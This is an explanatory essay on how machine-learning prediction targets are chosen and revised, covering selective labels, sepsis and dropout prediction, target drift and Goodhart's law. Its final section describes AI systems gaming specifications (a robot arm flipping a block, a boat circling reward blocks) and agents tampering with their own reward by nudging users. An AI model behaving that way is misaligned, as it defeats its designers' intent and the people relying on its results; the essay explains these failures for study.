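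The pneumonia records had an outcome for every patient, but sometimes a past decision prevents the outcome from happening. Many American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant, if released before trial, will miss a court date or commit another crime. A defendant who stays in jail cannot miss the court date, so the records contain no useful label for that person. Banks likewise never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid a loan. Researchers call this problem selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes it as pervasive.

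Selective labels do the most damage when the person who made the decision used information that is missing from the data. Suppose many defendants have identical files, and a judge jails the ones who seem nervous or evasive. If those defendants are in fact riskier, the ones who go free are safer than their files suggest. A model trained on the released defendants will then underestimate the risk of releasing those the judge jailed. The test set has the same gap, since it also contains only people whom judges released. A bank could fill some of the gap by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject, but a court would struggle to justify releasing dangerous defendants to collect data.

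Hidden treatment and selective labels result from decisions that people made before training, but a prediction can also change outcomes after a model goes into use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival and treats only those with the best chances. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse chances, so they lose their treatment, even though they benefit most from it because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

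As an invented example, suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long. The new policy therefore causes 20 extra deaths within six months for every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival in the two groups now differs more. A centre that monitored only AUC would think the model was doing well.

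AUC can also rise when patients benefit. If the centre had previously treated nobody and then began treating patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would improve and the AUC would also rise. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple setting in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the new policy depends on a single yes-or-no feature. Interpreting a change in AUC in that setting requires knowing what doctors did before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

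Calibration would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. In this example, only 20% of those patients would survive once the model was in use. But good calibration doesn't show that a model is useful either. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed any patient's chances. A model that helps doctors save high-risk patients should become miscalibrated, because fewer of those patients die than it predicted. Developers who withdraw or retrain a model whenever its accuracy drops could therefore discard one that works.

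### Targeting by risk or by benefit

Suppose a hospital has one place in a treatment programme and two candidates. Treatment would lower the first patient's risk of death from 60% to 58%, and the second patient's from 30% to 10%. Treating 100 patients like the second would prevent about 20 deaths, compared with about 2 for 100 patients like the first. But if the hospital used a model of baseline risk and chose the patient at higher risk, it would give the place to the first.

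When Y is a bad outcome, the two policies are:

- **Targeting by risk:** treat when E[Y(0) | X] is above a threshold.
- **Targeting by benefit:** treat when E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] is above a threshold.

Selecting people by their predicted risk and selecting them by how much an action is predicted to help them yield the same group if those at the highest risk also gain the most. Liu and colleagues argue in a working paper that institutions should investigate whether this is true. More generally, they want designers of automated decision systems to start from the whole sequence of prediction, decision and outcome, not from prediction alone.

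Liu and colleagues give the example of a US scheme that requires some unemployed people to use job-search and training services. The scheme selects people who seem likely to claim benefits for a long time. They report a 2003 study by Black and colleagues, whose model predicted the length of claims better than earlier models in other states. The predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from the services, so more accurate predictions would have done little to identify the people the services could help.

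Their data from Cook County, Illinois, are more mixed. For a time, the county used risk scores to recommend which defendants to release under supervision, which there meant electronic monitoring. Supervision appeared to prevent somewhat more missed court dates among higher-risk defendants, which gives some support to targeting by risk. But the estimated effect differed considerably by race and was larger on average for White non-Hispanic defendants than for other groups. Targeting by benefit could therefore change who gets monitored, and monitoring is a burden as well as a service. Liu and colleagues say their analysis is not enough to recommend a policy.

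There are also good reasons to target by risk. Many people think that help should go first to those who are worst off, even if others would gain more from it. Baseline risk is much easier to estimate than benefit. And a model of benefit won't help if nobody uses it. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues mention, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the job programme with the greatest estimated effect for each client, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

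### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin provides unusually detailed evidence on whether accurate risk predictions improve outcomes. In 2012, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. A score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students in earlier years had finished on time, according to the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. The system sorted students into low-, moderate- and high-risk groups, and the department advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first.

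*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The predictions ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

But the department wanted more students to graduate, and a high-risk label could contribute to that only if it led to effective help. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction a "self-negating" prophecy, because the help it prompts makes the predicted outcome less likely. To look for this effect, they compared students just on either side of the cut-off the department used to assign labels. These students were nearly identical, so any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off was probably an effect of the label. Changing a student's label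 from moderate to high risk seemed to raise the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the label could have had a substantial effect or none. The result also applies only to students near the cut-off, and it compares a high-risk label with a moderate-risk one, so it does not measure what would have happened without DEWS.

The researchers suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help. Liu and colleagues cite an example from Georgia State University that fits this explanation. A six-year randomised trial there found that an advising programme based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed.

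Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed predictions about individual students. They trained one model on everything known about a student and another on only the student's surroundings, such as school size and district income. For each model, they looked at the 11% of students with the worst scores, about the share that DEWS labelled high risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the full model's group and 68% in the simpler model's group. They argue that extra help would do about as much good in either group, since neither seemed to contain students who were almost certain to graduate without it.

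That conclusion depends on the assumption that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. The researchers point out that DEWS relied on the same assumption, and they found no clear differences in the effect between the groups they could test. A system based on surroundings would still miss struggling students in successful districts. Its accuracy also depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, so the researchers warn against assuming that it would work somewhere like New York City.

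Predicting outcomes for schools instead of students also changes how people can act on the predictions. Officials can reduce class sizes or improve buildings for a school, but not for a single student. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level predictions offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused DEWS and said it would explore tools that met schools' current needs.

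### When a forecast is enough

Many decisions require only a prediction of what will happen, not an estimate of an action's effect. Liu and colleagues borrow the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, and everyone knows it helps keep people dry, so a rain forecast is enough. They contrast this with a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug when the drug's effect is uncertain.

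In the umbrella case, the loss ℓ(D, Y) depends on the decision D and the outcome Y, and the decision does not affect the outcome. Past data are then enough to compare policies, because we can calculate the loss from carrying an umbrella on any recorded day, rainy or dry, even if nobody carried one. Short-term flu forecasts are often similar, since sending nurses to a region does not change how many people there will catch flu by next week. Closing schools might change that number, so for such choices epidemic modellers produce scenario projections, which describe what would happen to a whole population under different scenarios.

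A forecast can also be enough when the action affects the outcome, provided that the action works extremely well for almost everyone. Los Angeles County has used predictions of homelessness to decide whom to offer cash. If a large payment nearly always prevents homelessness, the people at the highest risk also gain the most from it. But the forecast doesn't show whether the payment has this effect, so that requires separate evidence.

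### What the data cannot settle

The strongest reason for caution about what-if targets is that they need assumptions, some of which no dataset can fully test. Liu and colleagues set out the usual ones, which are easiest to understand with the pneumonia patients:

- **No interference:** one patient's care does not affect another's outcome. This fails if intensive care is full and admitting one patient means turning another away.
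- **Overlap:** doctors sometimes chose each option for every kind of patient. If they had sent every patient with asthma to intensive care, the records would contain nothing about such patients at home.
- **Unconfoundedness:** among patients with the same recorded inputs, the choice of care was unrelated to how they would have done under each option. This fails if doctors acted on something they didn't write down, such as how breathless a patient looked.

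Developers can use the data to check for overlap but not unconfoundedness, because unconfoundedness concerns outcomes that never happened. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove a general version of this point. If two possible states of the world would produce the same data but have different values of the target, no method is guaranteed to approach the right value in both, however much data or computing power it uses.

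The invented table illustrates the proof. The 30% risk at home for all patients with asthma rests on the assumption that those kept at home were as ill as those in intensive care. Suppose instead that doctors kept only the mildest cases at home, and that 60% of those in intensive care would have died without it. The risk at home for the whole group would then be 57%. Every recorded number would stay the same, so no algorithm could determine from the table alone whether the risk is 30% or 57%.

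Without assumptions about how ill the groups were, we can calculate only a range for the risk of dying at home. Anywhere from none to all of the 900 patients with asthma in intensive care might have died at home, so the risk for the full 1,000 is between 3% and 93%. For patients without asthma, the range is 10.8% to 20.8%. Because the ranges overlap, we cannot tell from the table whether asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous at home. Assuming that intensive care never kills anyone who would have survived at home raises the lower limits to 7.5% and 11.2%, but the ranges still overlap. The researchers in the 1990s could tell that the asthma rule was dangerous because of what doctors already knew about asthma.

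In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so there is no need to assume unconfoundedness. If the trial is ethical to run and includes enough patients, it can measure the treatment's average effect in a group. It still records only one outcome for each person, either with or without the treatment. A developer can therefore check a forecast against what happened to each patient, but can check a prediction of benefit only by comparing groups.

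## How the search for a predictable target changes the task

Some useful targets, such as the benefit of a treatment, are hard to predict. When a model does badly on the target a team wanted, the team can shorten the prediction horizon, pick another outcome or loosen a definition, and train again. After a few rounds, the new task may serve the original goal better than the first one, or it may only be easier.

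### Why a relevant target can be hard to predict

In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) point out that each hour of delay in treating sepsis raises the risk of death. But when they tested models on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin, predictions got worse the further ahead the models had to predict, with all three scoring methods they used.

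*Early detection of sepsis utilizing deep learning* (Lauritsen, Kalør and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in records from several Danish hospitals. Its neural network had an AUC of 0.88 fifteen minutes before sepsis began, 0.84 three hours before, 0.79 ten hours before and 0.75 a day before. Part of the reason is that the early symptoms also occur in many other conditions, so even experienced doctors find sepsis hard to recognise.

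Another reason is that inputs are missing, and a better algorithm cannot recover them. Many ordinary wards measure vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature, less often than intensive care units do. Every Danish patient who developed sepsis had at least two vital signs on record in the last six hours before it began, but only 32% did between 24 and 30 hours before.

Sepsis is also rare at any given moment. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated a model from the software company Epic on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Patients developed sepsis in about 3% of visits, and the model produced a new score every 15 minutes, so very few scores came shortly before sepsis. Depending on the health system, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one that was followed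 by sepsis within four hours. That number fell to between 4 and 8 when the researchers counted sepsis at any later point in the stay. However, the AUC was lower for the longer window in all four systems. Whether changing a target makes it easier to predict can therefore depend on the metric.

When a prediction covers months or years, more can happen that the inputs could not have contained. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model whose AUC was 0.68 for diagnoses in the next 10 days and declined gradually as the horizon grew to 720 days.

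These comparisons work because each uses the same patients and methods throughout. Comparing different studies can make sepsis look easier to predict further ahead. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026), a systematic review, found an average AUC of 0.89 in studies that predicted sepsis up to four hours ahead and 0.93 in studies that looked further ahead. This is poor evidence of a real difference, because the uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially and the studies defined their windows differently.

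### How much warning is enough

Suppose 100 patients will develop sepsis, and without a model their doctors would start treatment when it begins. A model that predicts sepsis 12 hours ahead identifies 20 of them, a 6-hour model identifies 50, and a 1-hour model identifies 80. All three raise the same number of false alarms. If doctors act on every alarm at once, the 12-hour model brings treatment forward by 20 × 12 = 240 hours in total, the 6-hour model by 300 hours and the 1-hour model by 80. In this example, the 1-hour model is the most accurate but helps least, and the 6-hour model helps most even though it gives less warning than the 12-hour model.

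These numbers are invented, and in a real hospital some patients would already be receiving treatment. Lauritsen and colleagues checked whether patients had already received antibiotics or blood cultures (tests for infection in the blood). In one emergency department, the model had caught 39 of 236 patients by three hours before sepsis began, and 27 of them had received neither. By 24 hours before, it had caught only 17 of 149, but 15 of those had received neither. Doctors were more likely to learn something new from the earlier alarms, but there were about 19 false alarms for each correct one, compared with about 9 at three hours.

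The score also depends on when the model makes its predictions. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, used 19,976 Danish hospital admissions to train several versions of a sepsis model with the same inputs. Three of the versions differed as follows:

| When the model makes a prediction | Cases with sepsis to cases without | Best AUC | Best average precision |
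|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 12 hours before sepsis begins, or at a random time for other patients | 1 to 15 | 0.906 | 0.466 |
| Every 6 hours | 1 to 750 | 0.756 | 0.007 |
| Whenever staff assess the patient's vital signs | 1 to 244 | 0.779 | 0.192 |

Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser alarm settings. The version in the top row scores by far the best, but no ward could use it as tested, because nobody knows that a patient is exactly 12 hours from sepsis until the 12 hours have passed. It also incorrectly learned to treat high blood oxygen as a sign of sepsis.

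The version in the bottom row shows that relevance and predictability don't always conflict. When the model predicted only at staff assessments, the vital signs were nearly complete, and someone was already at the bedside to act on a warning. Average precision was 0.192, up from 0.007 when the model predicted every six hours. However, this version gives no warning about a patient whom staff aren't assessing.

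A team can also improve its score by changing the population the model covers. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), a model that predicted sepsis eight hours ahead had an AUC of 0.84 overall, 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care. A developer who limited the model to emergency departments could report 0.90 without improving its predictions.

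### A target that changed three times

Passi and Barocas watched a target change during a real project. One of them spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce company, conducting more than 50 interviews and taking over 400 pages of notes. The project was for a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want car loans and sells these "leads" to dealers.

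CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They all accepted that a good lead brings the dealer business, and they settled on defining one as someone for whom that particular dealer can arrange a loan. This changed the task to matching people with dealers.

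CarCorp had processed almost two million leads that year, but few dealers told it whom they had approved. The data scientists said they could not match anyone without those decisions. The company did have approximate credit scores for about 10% of its leads. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances of a loan, so the team decided to predict whether each person's score was above 500.

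This target was not easy to predict either. Many scores were recorded only as a range, such as 476 to 525, which includes people on both sides of the cut-off. Models that tried to separate these people did little better than chance. Free tax data did not help, and the team decided not to buy credit bureau data because it didn't know whether the data would be useful. Two months later, the company halted the project.

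Lead quality had become the ability to get a loan, then a dealer's decision, and then a credit score above 500. Each substitution was reasonable, but the small losses from each one accumulate. Suppose each quantity has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it and is related to earlier ones only through that one. In a simple linear model, the credit score would then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, with lead quality.

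The new target also changed how people thought about the goal. A business analyst explained the failure by saying that people have a thousand reasons for bad credit, most of which CarCorp could not record. This explains why credit scores are hard to predict, but not why the company could not improve its leads, which was the original aim.

Passi and Barocas describe this process as a "negotiated translation" between a vague goal and a problem that data can help solve. They do not think either target was clearly fairer. Matching would give most people a chance with some dealer, but it would repeat the dealers' past preferences, including any biases. The credit-score cut-off might encourage dealers to consider people they would previously have turned down, but people below 500 might never hear from a dealer. The staff did not explicitly discuss these consequences. Passi and Barocas chose this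 project because the changes were especially visible, so it can't show how common such changes are. They did see similar ones in other projects at the company.

### How data scientists revise a target

The fifteen data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed described making this kind of change often. They judged a target by five criteria: validity, predictability, simplicity, portability (whether it would work in another place or institution) and the resources it required. If a target failed on one of these, they had five main strategies for changing the task:

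- **Piggybacking** means reusing a specification from earlier work. A developer of essay-scoring software adopted the most widely used metric in the field. The model that scored best on it almost never gave an essay the top mark of six, and some students submitted 30 or more attempts trying to get one. The developer switched to a metric that left some chance of a perfect score.
- **Composing** means combining several recorded outcomes. One data scientist wanted to measure first-year university students' work ethic. He or she predicted each student's school grades from standardised test scores and treated grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. The results closely matched which students later stayed at university and graduated.
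- **Swapping** means replacing the outcome with another. A researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and changed to kidney disease. Some of the model's inputs were kidney measurements closely related to the definition of the new outcome, so its accuracy may have been partly built in.
- **Bridging** means predicting something cheap and checking it against something better but scarce. An online learning company had reading-test scores from only a few schools. Its data scientist used pupils' performance in an early lesson as a stand-in for reading ability, after checking it against the test scores that were available.
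- **Refining** means making small changes to a definition. A data scientist and a vet went through 20 to 30 versions of the rules for deciding from records whether a pet had a disease such as diabetes. They looked for animals that the rules had classified wrongly and stopped when they thought about 10% errors were acceptable.

Several interviewees had fixed cut-offs for predictive accuracy, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. The interviewees were more flexible about validity, especially if the stakes seemed low or they could compensate in another way, such as by changing the user interface. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that accuracy is easier to hold to a fixed standard because, unlike validity, it comes as a single number.

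If a team requires an AUC of 0.7 but sets no minimum for validity, its revisions will tend to favor targets that are easier to predict. Guerdan and colleagues call this selective loosening "standard erosion" and found signs of it in several projects. Their evidence comes from data scientists recalling their own work, and the clinicians and teachers who worked with them might remember the compromises differently.

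### An experiment on choosing targets

Guo and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on how people make this trade-off. They recruited 48 science and technology students who had all taken at least a machine-learning course or tutorial. Each participant chose prediction targets for two models, using data about university students during the COVID-19 pandemic. One model would find students with mental health problems so they could be offered therapy, and the other would find students whose academic performance had dropped so they could be offered tutoring.

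In each task, participants chose a target from ten yes-or-no survey outcomes. In the mental health task, these ranged from frequently worrying about one's mental health to frequently washing one's hands. Participants could use one outcome or join two with "or", which gave them 55 candidates (10 single and 45 paired). The system could train a model for any candidate and show its sensitivity, the share of true cases it correctly identified. Participants were instructed to consider both relevance and sensitivity, but could decide how to balance them.

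Each participant used two of four interfaces, one for each task, so 24 people used each interface:

- **Baseline** made no recommendations. Participants built candidates themselves and saw the sensitivity of each.
- **Performance First** ranked all 55 candidates by sensitivity.
- **Relevance First** ranked them by a relevance score from the text-similarity program that the researchers had compared with student judges.
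- **Pareto Front** showed both numbers. At the top it put candidates for which no alternative was better on one number without being worse on the other.

The table uses Hedges' g to measure the differences between the targets people finally chose. Hedges' g is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the values follow a bell curve, a g of 1 means that the average person in the higher group is above about 84% of the lower group.

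| Comparison | Relevance of the chosen target | Sensitivity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline compared with Relevance First | 1.14 lower | No effect size given |
| Baseline compared with Pareto Front | 1.16 lower | 0.84 higher |
| Performance First compared with Relevance First | 1.33 lower | 0.84 higher |
| Performance First compared with Pareto Front | 1.34 lower | 1.13 higher |

These are large effects. People who saw only sensitivity chose targets that were easier to predict and less relevant, even when the system recommended nothing. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias". The participants don't seem to have noticed it. With every interface, they rated their final choice as "moderately relevant" and, on average, said they had given relevance and predictability similar weight. One participant who used Performance First described noticing that some targets had higher sensitivity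 and then thinking of reasons they could be relevant.

The researchers also tracked which candidates people examined during a session. On the Baseline interface, participants started with relevant targets and gradually moved towards ones with higher sensitivity. With Relevance First, they moved in the same direction but kept to more relevant targets. With Performance First, they started with high-sensitivity targets and moved towards more relevant ones, but stayed fairly close to where they began. This looks more like an attempt to get both qualities than a general preference for easy targets, and the result seems to have depended on where people started and which numbers they could see.

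### How far the experiment can be trusted

The researchers measured relevance with the same score that two of the interfaces displayed. Participants who could see the score would naturally choose targets that did well on it, even if it was a poor measure of relevance. Before each selection task, participants had also looked at 30 pairs of targets and said which target in each pair was more relevant. To check for this effect, the researchers used a statistical model to turn those judgements into a new relevance score for every target.

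The pattern was the same, but the effects were smaller. Targets chosen with Performance First were less relevant than those chosen with Relevance First (g = 0.78) or Pareto Front (g = 0.84). The difference between Baseline and Pareto Front was 0.75 and fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.066). There is therefore good evidence that ranking targets by accuracy leads people to choose less relevant ones, but weaker evidence that people also do this without a ranking.

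The participants were also students, not professionals responsible for a student support service. Guo and colleagues think experts might pay less attention to accuracy scores because they know more about what makes a model useful. That is plausible, but the professional data scientists in the interviews also had stricter standards for accuracy than for validity.

The researchers built a trade-off between relevance and predictability into the tasks. In the mental health data, the more relevant outcomes were harder to predict. For the academic task, the researchers reused that data under new names and gave the most relevant name to the least predictable outcome. The experiment can therefore show how people respond when relevance and predictability conflict, but not how often the two conflict. Every interface trained models quickly, so we can't tell whether people would focus less on accuracy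 if each attempt took a week.

Sensitivity is also a limited measure of a model's quality, because a model that flags every student catches every true case. The instructions did not specify how much weight to give relevance, so a participant who gave up some relevance for a more sensitive model had not necessarily made a mistake.

### Telling drift from adaptation

A team has good reason to change the task in response to the data, because it often can't know what is predictable until it has trained a model. Guerdan and colleagues argue that making data scientists fix the whole specification before training, as some researchers want, would prevent them from finding workable solutions. The learning company's data scientist said that with unlimited data, the team would have collected test scores for everyone. Revision can also make a target more relevant, as it did when the vet corrected the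 disease definitions. A goal such as "lead quality" may be too vague to guide anyone until people have tried to define it.

The argument for calling this drift is that a team feels more pressure to improve accuracy than to keep the target relevant. It gets an accuracy score after every attempt, while evidence about relevance takes longer to collect and is easier to dispute. People can also justify a target after seeing that it scores well. A team might make five small, sensible-looking changes and never compare the last target with the original goal. A program that searched thousands of targets for the highest score would make this problem worse.

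Both descriptions fit some projects. A change is an adaptation if it does more for the original purpose, and drift if it only improves the model's score on its own target. To tell them apart, a team needs a measure that stays the same when the target changes:

1. Before training, write down which decision the predictions should improve, how to measure the improvement, and the least relevant target that would be acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues recommend setting minimum standards like this for each criterion.
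2. After changing the target, compare the old and new versions on that measure.
3. If there is no data for the comparison, ask people who know the field, and who have not seen the accuracy scores, whether the new target still meets the minimum.

In the invented sepsis example, the measure is the total number of hours by which patients get treatment earlier. Shortening the warning from 12 hours to 6 raises that total from 240 to 300, so the change is an adaptation. A further cut to 1 hour would improve accuracy again but reduce the total to 80, which makes it drift. The Danish model that predicted exactly 12 hours before sepsis also fails this test, because a ward could not use it at all.

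The answer can depend on the purpose. The researcher who swapped heart disease for kidney disease only wanted to demonstrate a new prediction method, and said the problem with the inputs would matter more in a clinic. CarCorp's change is harder to judge. Credit scores were clearly relevant, because adding them had improved the company's predictions of who could get a loan. But the company also needed to know how much information it lost by reducing the scores to a cut-off at 500. It could have tried to find out from the decisions that a few dealers shared.

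A team may find a good reason for its target only after choosing it. *Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients* (2026) describes an alarm with a 75-minute horizon, which came from taking five readings at 15-minute intervals. The researchers then argued that 75 minutes gives a nurse or doctor enough time to check the patient and call for help. AUC fell from 0.84 at 15 minutes to 0.78 at 75 and 0.74 at 120, so the choice looks like a reasonable compromise. To test whether 75 minutes is enough, they would need to measure how long staff take to respond.

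Sometimes the original measure is wrong, and a team should change it, but for a reason that would convince somebody who had not seen the accuracy scores. For example, nurses might explain that they cannot act on a sepsis warning until a doctor arrives, which would make a one-hour warning less useful than the team had assumed.

The test can also show that a team should stop. A data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues built a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill, while the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The team could not find a way around this and abandoned the project. The data scientist later learned that biostatisticians already had methods for this kind of data.

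## What optimisation does to an imperfect target

Once a team has chosen a proxy target and a metric, it searches for the model that scores best. A better search gives a better result if the score measures what people want, but can make things worse if it doesn't. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have the same worry about any objective that designers write down. Most of their examples concern agents, which take actions, and only some of the lessons carry over to models that just predict.

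### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down. In a boat-racing game, the designers rewarded the boat for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled, hitting the same blocks again and again.

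In both cases, the learning algorithm optimised the target it was given. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weaker algorithm might never have found such a trick, and might have ended up closer to what the designers wanted. Specifying the target correctly can therefore matter more as algorithms improve.

CSET distinguishes what designers want (the ideal specification) from the objective they write down (the design specification) and what the system does in use (the revealed specification). It applies these terms to a supervised model that Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but it trained the model on the résumés of people it had already hired. The engineers took several months to discover that the model gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

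Unlike the robot arm, the résumé model did nothing to raise its score. It took in a résumé and returned a number. A flu model likewise cannot admit extra patients to make its forecast come true, or change how hospitals count them. Krakovna and colleagues also worry about reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own objective, for example by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A passive predictor cannot do this. People who act on its predictions can change the outcome, but that is a separate problem that needs different safeguards.

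Some systems fall in between. A recommender system predicts what users will click on and then chooses what they see, so its output can alter the behaviour it predicts.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern in past data is likely to break down once people rely on it to control something. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this can happen:

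- **Regressional:** choosing cases with high scores also chooses cases with lucky errors.
- **Extremal:** the choice reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the relationship. An instrument may read too low, for instance, in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
- **Causal:** someone acts on the world and breaks the link between measure and goal. A company that builds many windmills in one place changes the wind speeds it used to plan them.
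- **Adversarial:** someone with other aims exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so they can occur with a passive predictor. The extremal effect is hard to foresee because, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), people may not notice a measure breaking down until they optimise it strongly. Causal and adversarial effects need someone or something that acts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves the word "adversarial" for systems that actively manipulate their own measure, and describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do so.

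The regressional effect has a simple formula. Suppose each case has a score Y = Y* + e, where the intended outcome Y* and the error e are independent, follow bell curves (normal distributions) and average zero. Among cases with a score of y, the expected error is:

E[e | Y = y] = y × Var(e) / (Var(Y*) + Var(e))

This follows because, for normal variables, the best estimate of e from Y is a straight line through zero with slope Cov(e, Y)/Var(Y). Since e is unrelated to Y*, Cov(e, Y) = Var(e) and Var(Y) = Var(Y*) + Var(e). Because e = Y − Y*, the expected error is also the amount by which Y* falls short of Y on average.

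If the two variances are equal, the error accounts for half of any score, on average. Cases that score 2 have an expected shortfall of 1, and cases that score 4 have an expected shortfall of 2. A team that takes the scores literally will be more disappointed the more selective it is. But the expected value of Y* also rises from 1 to 2, so being more selective still gives better cases on average. A team that knows the error's share of the variance can correct for the shortfall, here by halving every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

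A model that fits well under squared error already includes this correction, because independent errors in its training labels average out. The effect returns when developers choose between models. If they try a thousand models and keep the one with the best validation score, they have selected partly for luck, so that model will probably score worse on new data. This is one reason to keep a separate test set.

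### Errors with heavy tails

The formula depends on the bell curve, under which very large errors are extremely rare. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy tails can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a team accepts every case that scores above some cut-off and keeps raising the cut-off. If the errors are independent of Y* and have light enough tails, the average Y* of the accepted cases rises without limit, provided Y* has no upper limit. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than Y*, very high scores are most likely due to very large errors, and the average eventually falls back to that of the whole population, as if the team had picked cases at random.

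For example, suppose patients' true need follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and two hospitals record it imperfectly. The first hospital's records contain errors that follow a bell curve with a variance of 0.1. The second hospital's records are perfect, except that a typing mistake adds 10 points to one record in every thousand. At both hospitals, recorded need has a correlation of 0.95 with true need.

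| Accept patients with recorded need above | Average true need, bell-curve errors | Average true need, rare typing mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

Among a million patients at the second hospital, about 32 have a true need above 4, but 1,000 have a typing mistake that puts them there. (An error that is heavy-tailed in the strict sense has no maximum size. Here the mistakes are always 10 points, so the average would recover at much higher cut-offs.)

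El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call a Goodhart effect weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. For errors with thick tails, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, it may be counterproductive to accept fewer than the top 14%. Safely accepting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious, since it would have the second hospital stop at the top 32%, although average need there keeps rising until the hospital accepts only about the top 1%. Still, a high correlation across all patients is weak evidence that the measure tracks need among the few with the highest scores.

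These results mostly assume that the error is unrelated to Y*, which Kwa and colleagues concede is probably untrue in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and find that dependence between the goal and the error doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. They also give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which too much optimisation does harm. Dependent errors can also do harm without extreme selection. When a hospital used predicted cost to choose patients for extra care, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, even at ordinary scores.

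### Many models with the same score

Sometimes the target is right but good and bad models get similar scores. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave very differently in use.

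Their simplest example is an epidemic. A standard model divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. It has two parameters: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days for which they stay infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate:

dI/dt = β × (S/N) × I − I/D

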